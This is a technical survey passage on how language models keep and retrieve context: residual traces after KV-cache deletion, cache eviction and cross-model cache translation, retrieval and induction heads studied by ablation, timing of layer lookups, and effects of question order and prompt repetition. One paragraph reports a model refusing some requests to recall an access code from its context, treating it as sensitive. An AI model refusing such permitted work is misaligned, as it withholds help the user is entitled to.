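Long conversations accumulate outdated material. Removing it takes the least computation if you delete its cache entries and rotate the later keys to close the gap, but the later entries still reflect the deleted text.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, measured how much of the deleted text survives in the remaining stored state. One of their hypothetical histories states that Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien, that Mignola works for Dark Horse Comics and that Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then makes Stanton the creator. The answer to *Who employs the creator of Abe Sapien?* is now Pixar, but according to the earlier records it is Dark Horse Comics. Answering from the earlier records requires the old record about the creator.

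In one condition they hid that record with an attention mask. In another they deleted its entries and closed the gap. In a third they hid it and recomputed every later token without it, leaving all positions unchanged. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to 600 questions about the earlier records.

| Model | Full access | Old record hidden | Old entries deleted | Later tokens recomputed |
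|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.8 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 44.8 |

After the record's entry was deleted from the store, the models still answered most questions that depended on it. Recomputing the later tokens removed much of this ability. Because the positions stayed the same, the drop must come from the content of the later vectors. Some correct answers remained, partly because the right name usually still appeared somewhere in the text. The traces in the later vectors can also lower accuracy on questions about the current facts. Recomputing the later tokens raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on these questions from 84.2 to 95.7 per cent.

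These traces don't reliably replace the deleted words. In another test, a record gave a duration of 12 hours, and a later record changed the number to 18 and told the model to use the earlier unit. With the first record hidden, Qwen3-32B gave a complete answer in 36 of 60 cases. When Zhou and colleagues deleted that record from the text and encoded the rest again, the model did so in only 3. When only the old number was hidden and *hours* stayed visible, it did so in all 60. So the later tokens often carried the unit, but not always.

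When earlier text in long documents was hidden, the encodings still visible carried much less of the detail. Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B successive revisions of Wikipedia articles and asked 853 questions, nearly all about earlier versions or about what had changed. The model answered 68.3 per cent of them completely with everything visible and 14.1 per cent with the earlier revisions hidden. It answered 66.2 per cent completely when only the passages that later revisions had replaced or deleted were hidden.

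Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *KVEraser*, used a harder test of forgetting. They put two sentences into a long text, each giving a different magic number for the same random key, then removed the first sentence and asked for the number. Deleting the first sentence's entries and shifting the rest worked badly, as did recomputing 15 per cent of the later text, either next to the deletion or near the end. Recomputing all the later text worked almost perfectly, and so did a trained module that left the later entries unchanged and replaced the deleted ones with new vectors, chosen to counteract the deleted sentence's traces. The surviving number was therefore still available in the later entries, even though the model often failed to give it as the only answer.

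A much smaller repair is enough if it covers the right text. *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of the same test on five models, the largest with 235 billion parameters. Recomputing 2 per cent of the text after the deletion, in whole sentences or paragraphs that resembled the question, got 89.6 to 100 per cent of answers exactly right. Recomputing the same number of scattered tokens, chosen by the same measure of resemblance, scored more than 80 points lower on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.3 70B. One likely reason is that an isolated token still attends to neighbours whose vectors contain traces of the deleted sentence, whereas tokens in a recomputed sentence can also attend to one another's fresh vectors.

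### Which entries recall depends on

Methods such as TOVA, which drop entries to save memory, can lose details that only a later question needs. The attention formula shows why both dropping and merging can hurt. For any query, the head's output is

o = (Σ_kept e^(a) v + Σ_dropped e^(a) v) / (Σ_kept e^(a) + Σ_dropped e^(a))

where a is the score of an entry and v its value. Deleting entries removes the second sum from both the top and the bottom. Each dropped term may be tiny, but *ResKV* (2026) points out that many low-scoring tokens together can carry a substantial share of the weight. The alternative is to merge the dropped entries into the ones that remain. This saves some of the missing information but alters the keys and values of the remaining tokens, which makes it risky for a token that the model has to reproduce exactly. *ResKV* therefore keeps a separate account of the dropped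 entries.

A test by Zhou and colleagues shows that the choice of entries can matter more than how recent they are. They used stories in which people carry objects around, hidden in 32,000 tokens of book text. If someone drops an object and then leaves, an earlier movement determines where the object is. Three models gave 17 to 25 fewer correct answers per 100 about where objects had been when all but each person's last movement was hidden. With a rule that also kept the movements needed to trace the objects, the models scored within one to three answers of their results with full access. Some of these entries look obsolete but are the only dependable source for the answer. The test was hard for these models even with full access, which produced only 25 to 40 correct answers per 100.

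### Giving one model's cache to another

Any model with the right tokenizer can read a text, but a cache depends on the matrices of the model that made it. Two models may not even store the same number of values per token. Translating one model's cache into another's format tests how much of the encoding the two models share.

Much of the stored encoding is common to related models. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026) fitted linear maps between the caches of Qwen3 models and found that one regression captured a large part of the variation in the most predictable layers. The more similar two models were in design and depth, the more sharply each layer of one matched a particular layer of the other. The choice of source layers affects how well a translated cache works. In *BridgeKV* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B encoded a text and Llama 3.2 1B answered questions from the translated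 cache. Matching layers in order gave an F1 of 53.8 out of 100, while feeding each layer a weighted combination of source layers gave 63.2.

Kvedaras and Rasymas showed with Kimi models that a translated cache could preserve the location of a code but lose its digits. They also translated caches in both directions between Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, which store context in the same layout, partly as keys and values and partly as fixed-size tables. With the trained translator, Qwen3.8 answered questions about as well from Qwen3.5's cache as from its own. It also recalled an access code in all 12 trials at 128,000 tokens, although the translator had been trained on prompts of at most 8,000 tokens.

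Translation worked less well for the Kimi pair, partly because the two models treat position differently. Kimi-VL rotates part of what it stores, while the attention layers of Kimi-Linear use no rotation. When the translator worked on the vectors before rotation, with the token identities supplied, exact recall was 95 per cent at 32,000 tokens. When it worked on the rotated vectors, exact recall was 25 per cent at 32,000 tokens and zero at 64,000. The linear maps had learned to undo the rotation only at the lengths in their training data.

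Repeated translation caused further losses, whereas copying text back and forth would have lost nothing. In a conversation where the two Kimi models took turns, the software translated the whole history at every switch, including parts it had already translated. By the fifth turn the F1 score had fallen to 0.22, compared with 0.65 when the answering model encoded the text afresh. Translating each part only once kept the score at 0.60.

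A cache passed from one model to another can also carry over habits of the model that encoded it, even when the words of the prompt stay the same. Qwen3.8 refused 2 of 100 requests for the access code because it treated the code as sensitive. Qwen3.5 refused none when it encoded the text itself, but 6 when it worked from Qwen3.8's translated cache. Habits also passed in the other direction. Qwen3.5 begins 32 per cent of its answers on one test with a stray space, and Qwen3.8 never does. When Qwen3.8 received a plain copy of Qwen3.5's tables, 28 per cent of its answers began with a stray space, and a linear correction of the tables removed the spaces. Kvedaras and Rasymas observed this in only one pair of models, with two markers.

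## Experiments that switch off or redirect attention heads

Researchers can also keep the prompt fixed and intervene on the attention heads that read the stored state. In an ablation, they disable a head, usually by replacing its output with zeros or with its average output on unrelated text. In patching, they copy a head's output or a hidden state from one place or run to another. If an ablation removes one ability and leaves the others intact, that ability depended on the disabled heads.

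### How an induction head copies a string

Suppose a lease names a tenant called Zorvane, an invented surname that the tokenizer splits into *Z*, *orv* and *ane*. Many pages later, the model is writing the name again and has just produced *Z*. A head that matched this *Z* with the earlier one would fetch *Z*, but the model needs the token that followed it. Two heads in different layers solve the problem together:

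1. While the network encodes the lease, a head in a lower layer attends from each position to the one just before it and copies information about the token there. The hidden state at *orv* then represents both *orv* and the fact that *Z* came before it.
2. An induction head in a higher layer computes its keys from these hidden states, so its key at *orv* represents "comes after *Z*". Its query at the new *Z* matches that key. The head returns the value at *orv*, which raises the score of *orv* as the next token.
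3. Once the model has written *orv*, the same head matches "comes after *orv*" and returns *ane*.

The lower head always attends to the previous token, while the induction head chooses tokens by their content. The two must be in different layers because a head can read only its own layer's entries. The procedure requires no knowledge of the name, so it also copies random strings. If *Z* occurs several times in the lease, followed by a different token each time, the induction head finds several matches and needs more of the preceding text to choose between them.

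### Retrieval heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already begun, but to answer a question about a document, a model must first find the right passage, which may share few words with the question. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads that do this. They hid a sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answered. In one case, the needle was a claim that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

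For each token of the model's answer, Wu and colleagues checked where each head put its largest attention weight. They counted a copy if that position was inside the needle and held the same token the model was producing. A head's retrieval score is the number of needle tokens it copied divided by the length of the needle, so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. They averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths.

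A head counted as a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. In every model, about 3 to 6 per cent of the heads qualified, which the paper summarises as less than 5 per cent. Another 45 to 73 per cent scored zero. When a model was trained further, including on longer contexts, it used largely the same heads as the original. The ability to copy from far back therefore seems to come from the initial training, even when that training used short texts.

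Wu and colleagues then disabled the highest-scoring heads. With 50 of them off, about 5 per cent of all heads, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test. Disabling 50 randomly chosen heads did much less damage. The models still wrote fluently but made up answers, such as going to the beach in San Francisco. With only the strongest heads off, a model might recover the sandwich and leave out the park, so different heads seem to retrieve different parts of the needle.

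In an intact model, some wrong answers came from retrieval heads attending to the wrong part of the text. When the model invented an answer, these heads mostly attended to the first token. This fits the earlier explanation that a head with nothing relevant to fetch must still put its attention weight on some token.

Disabling heads doesn't change the first layer's values, so the wording is still in the cache when the model invents an answer. But it can change the vectors stored in higher layers, because a disabled head no longer contributes to them. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate a failure to find the needle from a change in how the network encodes it.

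The effect extends beyond planted sentences. Disabling retrieval heads lowered Mistral 7B's F1 score by up to 23.1 per cent on questions about news articles too recent to be in its training data, while disabling random heads made no significant difference. On questions of general knowledge and reasoning, retrieval heads hardly mattered when the model answered directly but mattered a great deal when it wrote out its reasoning first, apparently because it then has to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps.

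### Finding a passage and copying its words

The retrieval score counts only word-for-word copying, so it can miss a head that finds the relevant passage without copying from it. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead scored heads by how much attention they pay from the question's tokens to the passages containing the answer, using 70 realistic questions about long chat histories. In Llama 3.1 8B, only 8 of their top 32 heads were also in the top 32 by retrieval score. Disabling their 32 heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while disabling the top 32 by retrieval score did much less damage.

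These heads also worked as a search engine. Llama 3.1 8B processed the full text, and software ranked the passages by how much attention the heads gave each one. On a benchmark of long chat histories, the top ten passages included 91.8 per cent of the relevant ones, compared with 79.2 per cent for the better of two dedicated search models. Giving the model only the top passages in a second run improved its answers by more than 10 per cent over giving it everything. So in the first run, some heads had often picked out the right passage, but the model used it less well than in the second.

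The set of heads also varies with the length of the text. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts text and images, and found that the heads identified at 8,000 tokens overlapped only partly with those identified at 128,000. Both sets were necessary at both lengths. Disabling the heads found at 8,000 tokens cut accuracy on texts of 100,000 tokens or more to 9.1 per cent for facts in text and to zero for images. Disabling those found at 128,000 cut both accuracies to zero on texts of 8,000 to 35,000 tokens.

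If retrieval heads are important for recall, training that strengthens them should improve answers from long texts. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) had a model answer ordinary user requests twice, once intact and once with its retrieval heads disabled, and then trained it to prefer the intact answers. The requests averaged only 64 tokens. On HELMET, a set of long-text tests, the average score of Llama 3.1 8B at 128,000 tokens rose from 46.4 to 48.7. The same training with randomly chosen heads disabled raised it to 47.0, so about a quarter of the gain did not depend on targeting retrieval heads.

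The gains were larger on tasks that require the model to refer back to particular passages. The score for writing answers with citations rose from 3.1 to 5.3, which is still very low. In Qwen3 8B, the average gain at 128,000 tokens was under one point, and disabling random heads worked slightly better. Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference to how retrieval is spread across heads, since the models that concentrate it in a few heads gained the most.

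### Rotary encoding and matches over long distances

Because rotary encoding makes attention scores depend on distance, it might interfere with matches between distant tokens. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026), by an independent researcher, tested this in models with seven to eight billion parameters, using needles that contained a passphrase of five random characters. Disabling the 87 retrieval heads of OLMo-2 7B reduced recall from 100 per cent to zero, while disabling 87 random heads had no effect.

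Developers raise the base setting of rotary encoding to support longer texts, which makes the slowest pairs of numbers rotate even more slowly. Llama 2 7B, with a base of 10,000, had 42 retrieval heads. Llama 3.1 8B, with a base of 500,000, had 47, and Qwen2.5 7B, with a base of a million, had 59. A higher base doesn't seem to prevent these heads from forming, although the models also differ in training data and design.

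Bayram then set some of the 128 numbers in the retrieval heads' queries and keys to zero. Removing the 32 slowest-rotating numbers reduced recall to 18 per cent, while removing 32 random ones left it at 98 per cent. The rotation speeds make this plausible. Over 2,000 tokens, the fastest pair of numbers in OLMo-2 turns by 2,000 radians, or about 318 full circles, while the slowest turns by about 0.005 radians. In the slow pairs, a query and a key that match in content still point in nearly the same direction, so a head can use these pairs to find something by its content, regardless of its position. The fast pairs are better suited to picking out nearby positions. The slow pairs also mattered most in each of the other four models that Bayram tested this way.

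In these models, 4.1 to 8.5 per cent of heads qualified as retrieval heads, so the figure of under 5 per cent depends on the model and the detection method. Bayram's main detector recorded where each head attended at the position just before the answer, and a stricter one tracked attention while the model wrote the answer. The two agreed on only 22 per cent of the heads they identified in Qwen2.5 7B. Individual heads are therefore hard to label reliably from their attention, even when disabling a whole set has a clear effect.

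### What attention weights leave out

A head's output depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. If one entry has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5, they contribute vectors of length 0.09 and 0.5. The second entry contributes more than five times as much as the first, with a ninth of the attention weight.

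The value may also describe something other than the token at its position. Li found conclusions stored at punctuation marks and line breaks. A head that attends to a full stop may be fetching the result of applying a cancellation rule, and the attention weight alone would not show this.

The blog post *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* demonstrates the problem in a very small transformer that its author trained to output the bit at a given address in a list of memory cells. Flipping the bit in the addressed cell changed the output about 99.5 per cent of the time, and flipping any other cell changed it about 0.5 per cent of the time, so the model was reading the right cell. With a short list, one layer attended strongly to the addressed cell. With a longer list, attention from the last position hardly concentrated on the correct cell for most addresses. The lookup was spread over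 several heads and layers, and only patching, which restored the original hidden state at one position and layer at a time, revealed the route.

Attention weights can help identify which heads to examine, but showing what those heads do requires an intervention. For retrieval heads, ablations are therefore stronger evidence than retrieval scores. Ablations can mislead too, because other heads may take over a disabled head's work and make it look unimportant even though it normally does the job.

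### Copying tokens and copying whole words

The token erasure experiment suggested that the network merges the tokens of a familiar word into one representation at the last token. If so, a model could copy *windowpane* either one token at a time or as a unit. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that models do both, using largely separate sets of heads called token induction heads and concept induction heads.

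To tell them apart, they built prompts in which a row of random tokens appears twice. The first copy is followed by a word of several tokens, such as *waxwing* (*w*, *ax*, *wing*), and the second by only the word's first token, *w*. They ran the model on this prompt and recorded each head's output at the last random token before the second *w*. They then replaced the first half of the prompt with different tokens, so that the model had nothing to copy from, and ran the model again, inserting one head's recorded output at a time at the same position.

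The researchers measured whether the insertion made *ax* more likely after *w*. The next token after the insertion point is *w*, so a head that copies one token at a time would contribute only *w*. If a head's output there also makes *ax* more likely one step later, that output probably carries the whole word. The head's concept copying score is this increase in probability, averaged over 1,024 names and phrases. For the token copying score, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured whether the head's output raised the probability of the next one.

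In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo-2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, the highest-scoring concept heads were mostly different from the highest-scoring token heads. The concept heads were mainly in the early-middle layers, while the token heads were more scattered and more common in late layers. Some heads also raised the probability of a second random token, but by at most a third as much as the best concept heads did for real names. The concept heads therefore seem to copy meaningful units rather than any two tokens in a row.

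Token heads and concept heads attend to different places. Suppose the model is copying *the false azure in the windowpane* and has just written the second *the*. Llama 2 splits *windowpane* into *window*, *p* and *ane*. Its token heads attend to *window*, the next token to write, and its concept heads attend to *ane*, where the representation of the whole word should be. To allow for the problem with attention weights, Feucht and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of its value vector before comparing them. However, one of the strongest token heads in Llama 2 also attends to *ane*.

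They then disabled each set in Llama 2 7B, starting with the highest-scoring heads, by replacing the heads' outputs with their averages over unrelated documents. The tasks gave the model a list of ten words followed by a second list to complete, which contained either the same words or changed versions of them.

| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | fails | no effect |
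| Copying English words | no effect | no effect |
| Putting words in capitals | little effect | little effect |
| Translating words | little effect | accuracy falls |
| Giving synonyms or antonyms | little effect | accuracy falls |

Llama 2 could copy English words with either its token heads or its concept heads, so removing one set did no harm. It could copy random tokens only with token heads. Translation depended on the concept heads, because the French for *potatoes* has a different number of tokens and shares no words with the English. Llama 3 8B and OLMo-2 7B behaved much the same way, but the results of disabling token heads were less clear in Pythia. The difference between the two sets was smaller for single-token words.

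Feucht and colleagues also asked Llama 2 7B to copy whole sentences with its top 32 token heads disabled, about 3 per cent of its heads. Given a sentence from Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire* in which the narrator rereads his comments on a poem, the altered model dropped the phrase *not without pleasure*, changed *in many cases* to *many times*, and moved the *opalescent light* to the end of the sentence. The result was a grammatical paraphrase with nearly the same meaning. When Llama 3 8B was asked to copy a short piece of Python code under the same condition, it replaced the loop with a one-line equivalent.

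Patching suggests that the concept heads pass on meanings that the model can express in several languages. Feucht and colleagues recorded the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama 2 translated the word for *child* from Spanish into Italian. When they inserted these outputs while the model was translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese, it wrote the Chinese word for *child*. Patching a different set of heads changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

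The paraphrase is the most important of these results for the dispute over rereading. With 32 of its 1,024 heads disabled, the model could still retrieve the meaning of the sentence in its context but could no longer reproduce the wording. A model can therefore have a passage in its context, retrieve it and still misquote it. The researchers caused this failure by disabling selected heads, and they chose 32 because that number made the effect visible without stopping the model from copying altogether. The result shows that exact wording and meaning reach the output by partly separate routes, but it doesn't show how often an intact model relies on the wrong route.

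### The comparison with human reading

Feucht and colleagues took the idea of two routes from psychology. According to one account of reading, skilled readers use both a route that converts letters into sounds piece by piece and a route that goes directly from a whole written word to its meaning. Damage to the letter-to-sound route can cause deep dyslexia, in which people understand written words but can't sound out their letters. In 1966, the psychologists John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described a patient with a brain injury who read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school". A model without its token heads makes similar errors, keeping a word's meaning but losing its form.

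The analogy covers little beyond the pattern of errors and the independence of the two routes. The patient's damage affected how he got from print to words, while both kinds of induction head read vectors the network has already computed from its input. Tokens are only loosely like letters, because many common words are a single token, and nothing in the model corresponds to sounding out a word. The patient replaced single words, whereas the altered model rearranged a whole sentence.

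A reader without brain damage can slow down and copy an unfamiliar word letter by letter, checking the page after each one. The token heads are a transformer's closest equivalent, since they look up one token at a time. But their matches depend on which token came before, and they read an encoding of the text.

### Lookups that come too early

Some errors may arise because a head looks up an entry before the network has finished working it out. Suppose a user writes that a man on his way to fish walks over to the bank, then asks whether he can use an ATM there. The network needs several layers to work out, at the position of *bank*, that the word means a riverbank. Meanwhile, the question's positions are going through the same layers. If their heads read the entry for *bank* in layer 10, and the network doesn't settle its meaning until layer 20, the entry may still suggest a financial institution.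 Entries in higher layers reflect the settled meaning, but heads may read them too late to change the answer.

Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, called this the race conditions hypothesis, after a software bug in which two processes run in parallel and one needs a result that the other hasn't produced yet. They tested it mainly on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Some prompts contained a cue (such as *I am holding a fishing rod*), an ambiguous word and a yes-or-no question about that word. Others gave a country's capital a new name or implied whether a soldier was a man or a woman. Adding up to five irrelevant sentences around the cue sharply reduced accuracy.

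The first step was to establish when the question's positions read from the ambiguous word. Preventing all other positions from attending to the cue, five layers at a time, lowered accuracy in the first half of the network and made almost no difference in the second half. Hiding the irrelevant sentences raised accuracy, again only in the first half. The model's answer also became readable from the last position at around layer 20, about halfway through the network.

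They then changed the entry for the ambiguous word itself:

- They replaced its hidden state with the one from a prompt without the irrelevant sentences, at the same layer. Accuracy rose.
- They took its hidden state from a later layer of the same run and inserted it at an earlier layer, which is called back-patching. Accuracy rose again, although the model received no new information about the text.
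- They repeated the back-patching but held the inserted state constant through the layers in between, so that it got no additional processing. The gain was similar, which suggests that what mattered was having the finished state early enough.

In a control test, adding random noise to the hidden state helped only slightly. The gains from patching are still an upper limit, because the researchers tried many layers for each pair of questions and counted a success if any layer worked. In normal use, a model has no information about which word to patch, or where. The prompts were also designed to be difficult, so the experiments show that early lookups can cause errors but not how many ordinary errors they cause.

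Back-patching came from research on questions that require looking up two facts in sequence. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) used it to test whether a model may work out the first fact too late to look up the second. Copying states from later layers into earlier ones corrected some wrong answers. In the Llama models, this worked more often at the last position of the prompt than at the end of the description of the first fact.

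### What later tests found about timing

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, partly agree. They studied prompts such as *Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is*, where the answer is Leopold. In 568 such cases about people, Llama 2 7B gave the right name 52.3 per cent of the time and stopped one step early, naming the mother, 42.4 per cent of the time. Because of the causal mask, the vectors at *mother* are the same as in the prompt *Mozart's mother is*, so the high layers there already contain a strong signal for her name, Maria. The last position picks up this signal at around layer 28, which leaves only three or four layers to look up Maria's husband, and the signal strengthens *Maria* more than it strengthens *Leopold*.

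They then relaxed the rule that each layer reads only its own entries. They added an attention step that lets positions in layer 6 read the hidden states of all higher layers, and then the network runs again. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on two-step questions rose from 8.8 to 42.7 per cent. In the Mozart example, the new step fetched the states at *mother* from layers 27 to 30, as the hypothesis would suggest. Part of the improvement may come from training the added step on these kinds of task. But in a separate test on sums, the same training helped less the further above layer 6 they placed the step, so access to finished results early in the network seemed to matter.

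Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, challenge the view that a model must finish one step before it begins the next. They used questions that chain up to four facts, and decoded hidden states by inserting them into a second prompt that makes the model put their content into words. With two facts, the intermediate answer appeared before the final one, but with four the order often reversed. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average (at the last position), and the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6 (at the position of the question's subject). They propose that the early layers recall many related facts at once, sometimes including the answer, and that attention in later layers selects from these.

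Their questions draw on facts the model learned in training, so it can sometimes reach the answer by association. It can't do that when it has to find the insurer of an invented landlord in a lease, so the order of the steps should matter more there.

Others have tested for a critical window, a range of layers in which the context still affects the answer. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that shifting the vector of an input word, such as *January*, towards another month mattered in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, while changing the last position's vector mattered most in the final third. Lepori and colleagues also reported a transition, but lower in the network.

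Models that process images provide evidence on both sides. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) tested three such models on the same tasks in text and in images, such as counting the bananas in a list of words or in a picture. The models did better with text. The image vectors became similar to those for the equivalent text only in later layers, too late for the question's token positions to make full use of them. Copying these later vectors into earlier layers (back-patching) closed about a third of the performance gap on average, without any training.

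Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, found a different order of events in PaliGemma 3B, a small Google model with 18 layers. They replaced the image vectors in layers 15 to 17 with those from layers 2 to 4, and the model's predictions hardly changed. The divergence between the original and altered probabilities averaged 0.20, compared with 34.23 when they did the same to the text vectors. The image entries are ready almost from the start, and the text positions attend little to them until the last few layers, so reading them too early can't explain the model's errors with images.

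## Tests of question order and repeated prompts

If models lose accuracy because they encode a document before they reach the question, then putting the question first or giving the whole prompt twice should help, even though neither adds information. If consulting the stored state were as good as rereading the text, repeating the prompt should make little difference.

### Question first and question last

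Putting the question first makes answers worse in most tests. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 decoder-only models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four sets of four-option reading-comprehension questions. The models answered 69.3 per cent correctly when the passage came first and 54.5 per cent when the question and options came first, which was about the same as their score with no passage at all.

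The causal mask also makes this arrangement harder for the network. Suppose the options for the boiler question are *tenant*, *landlord*, *insurer* and *council*. If the lease comes first, the network can look up the boiler clause at each option's position and store whether that option fits it. If the options come first, their vectors contain nothing from the lease, so at the last position the network has to match the options with the clause in a single pass through the layers.

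Ok and Lee tested this account by changing the attention, the hidden states and the prompt:

| Arrangement | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Passage first | 69.3 |
| Passage first, options blocked from attending to the passage | 42.5 |
| Question and options first | 54.5 |
| Question and options first, with the options' hidden states copied from the passage-first run | 60.5 |
| Question and options first, options repeated after the passage | 62.8 |

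The two repairs recovered about 40 and 56 per cent of the lost accuracy. The blocking result is harder to interpret. The score fell well below what the models reach without a passage, so the block must have disrupted something else.

Forgetting and unfamiliarity with the format explained the gap poorly. The models could repeat the options word for word slightly more often when the options came first, so they hadn't forgotten them. Five worked examples of the format raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The gap shrank to 2.3 points in Flan-T5, an older Google model whose separate encoder lets every position attend to every other, and almost vanished in Dream, which also allows attention in both directions.

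The mask does not fully explain the gap. When the question comes first, the passage's vectors can draw on both question and options, so the network could store at the boiler clause which option it supports, and the last position could retrieve that. Ok and Lee acknowledge that an ideal final step could make up for options encoded without the passage. The models evidently store little such information, which agrees with Acharya and colleagues' finding that a question placed before a word had no measurable effect on the word's encoding. The models may store so little partly because questions about a passage usually follow it in training text. Ok and Lee found the same gap before and after a model was trained as a chatbot, but this does not rule out that explanation, because both versions had learned from the same ordinary text.

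The effect also appears outside multiple choice. When ten models answered open questions from five passages, only one of which held the answer, their F1 scores were 15.1 points lower with the question before the passages. The effect persists in a stronger model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. With its reasoning mode off, it scored 87.4 per cent with the passage first and 75.5 per cent with the question and options first. Asking it to work step by step cut the gap from 11.8 points to 2.0.

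These tasks mostly require understanding a passage as a whole. Putting the question first might still help on a task like the list of birth years, where the network would only have to run one simple check at each entry.

### Asking a model to read again

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a problem, then the words "Read the question again:" and the same problem. They ran 112 experiments on 14 sets of arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic problems. With OpenAI's davinci-003, rereading raised accuracy on arithmetic by an average of 3.8 points when the model answered directly and 2.2 when it worked step by step. ChatGPT improved in 71 per cent of its experiments. It got worse mostly on problems that it already worked through step by step without being asked. Accuracy peaked at two or three readings and then declined, partly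 because too many copies led the models to repeat the question instead of answering it.

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent the prompt twice with no added instruction. They tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks were multiple choice and ran in two orders, for a total of 70 tests across the models. Without reasoning, repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 47 tests and significantly worsened them in none. If repetition had no effect, three or four improvements and about as many declines would have met their significance threshold by chance.

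The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question than when they came after it. The encoding argument predicts this, because when the options come first, the network encodes them before it processes the question.

Repeating the prompt helped most on two tasks that Leviathan and colleagues designed to show the effect. In one, the model gets a list of 50 names and must give the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, answered 21.33 per cent correctly with one copy of the prompt and 97.33 per cent with two. On both tasks, three copies often worked much better than two. Padding the prompt with full stops to the length of two copies did not help, so for these models the content of the second copy mattered, not just its length.

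The advantage of repeating the prompt nearly disappeared when models reasoned step by step, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues expected this because reasoning often begins by repeating parts of the prompt.

The original experiment ran in February and March 2025. *Copy-Pasting Your Prompt Twice Makes LLMs Smarter*, a blog post by the software vendor Orq.ai, reports that the gains persisted in 334 runs on 13 newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. The post is weaker evidence than the original experiment because it comes from a vendor's blog, and these models are older than the strongest ones of December 2026.

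### The list of names, read once and read twice

In the example Leviathan and colleagues print, the 25th name is Paul Sanchez. When the network first encodes that name, it can draw on the 24 names before it. It could count them, but the list isn't numbered and nothing so far indicates that a count will be needed. If the network didn't store a count anyway, the last few token positions have to compute it from the whole list in one pass through the layers.

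The second copy follows the words *What's the 25th name?*, so at every name the network can use the request and the number 25, which is available from the first layer. The vectors at the second *Paul Sanchez* can therefore contain a count made for this purpose, the result of comparing that count with 25, and a marker that this is the requested name. The vectors at the first *Paul Sanchez* could contain these only by chance or if the network routinely computed them. If the network stores such a marker, the last position can search for it by content instead of searching by place, and attention does that well.

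The other designed task shows a second advantage of repeating the prompt. The model gets a list of 40 entries drawn from only ten names and must say which name stands between Carlos Davis and Bruce Phillips, in this case Leonard Kalman. On the first pass, the vectors at that occurrence of *Leonard Kalman* can record that Carlos Davis came before, but not that Bruce Phillips comes next, because the mask blocks attention to later tokens. On the second pass, the model can attend to the same stretch of the first copy, including the name that followed.

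All this describes what the vectors can contain. Leviathan and colleagues did not look inside the models, and they leave the difference between the two copies' vectors to later work. Xu and colleagues plotted the attention in Llama 2 and found that tokens in the second reading attended to later tokens of the first. This account requires that attention pattern, but the plots don't show what information the attention retrieved. The patching experiment by Ok and Lee is stronger evidence, although it concerns answer options. Accuracy rose when they replaced hidden states computed without the passage in view with states computed with it in view.

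### Repeating only part of the prompt

A second copy of the prompt doubles the size of the cache, which takes a lot of memory for long documents. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, repeat only the tokens that are hardest for the model to predict, as measured by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave each one. A token with a probability of one half scores 0.7 and one with a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9, so names and figures tend to score high and function words low. A small added network uses the hidden states partway up the model to estimate which tokens would score highest, and the software appends the top 15 per cent after the prompt, under the line "Pay attention to these key tokens:".

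On seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 66.9 per cent with a single prompt, 68.5 with two full copies and 68.3 with only the selected tokens repeated. But full repetition lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 62.5 to 60.3, while selective repetition raised it to 63.2. Repeating random or highly predictable tokens helped much less. Repeating whole words worked better than repeating fragments, and including one neighbouring word on each side worked better still, so the model seems to need enough of the text to recognise where a fragment comes from. On texts of 8,000 tokens, repeating 30 per cent of the tokens with their neighbours gave 83.8 per cent, compared with 82.3 for full repetition and 80.0 for none. At 16,000 tokens the gain was under a point.

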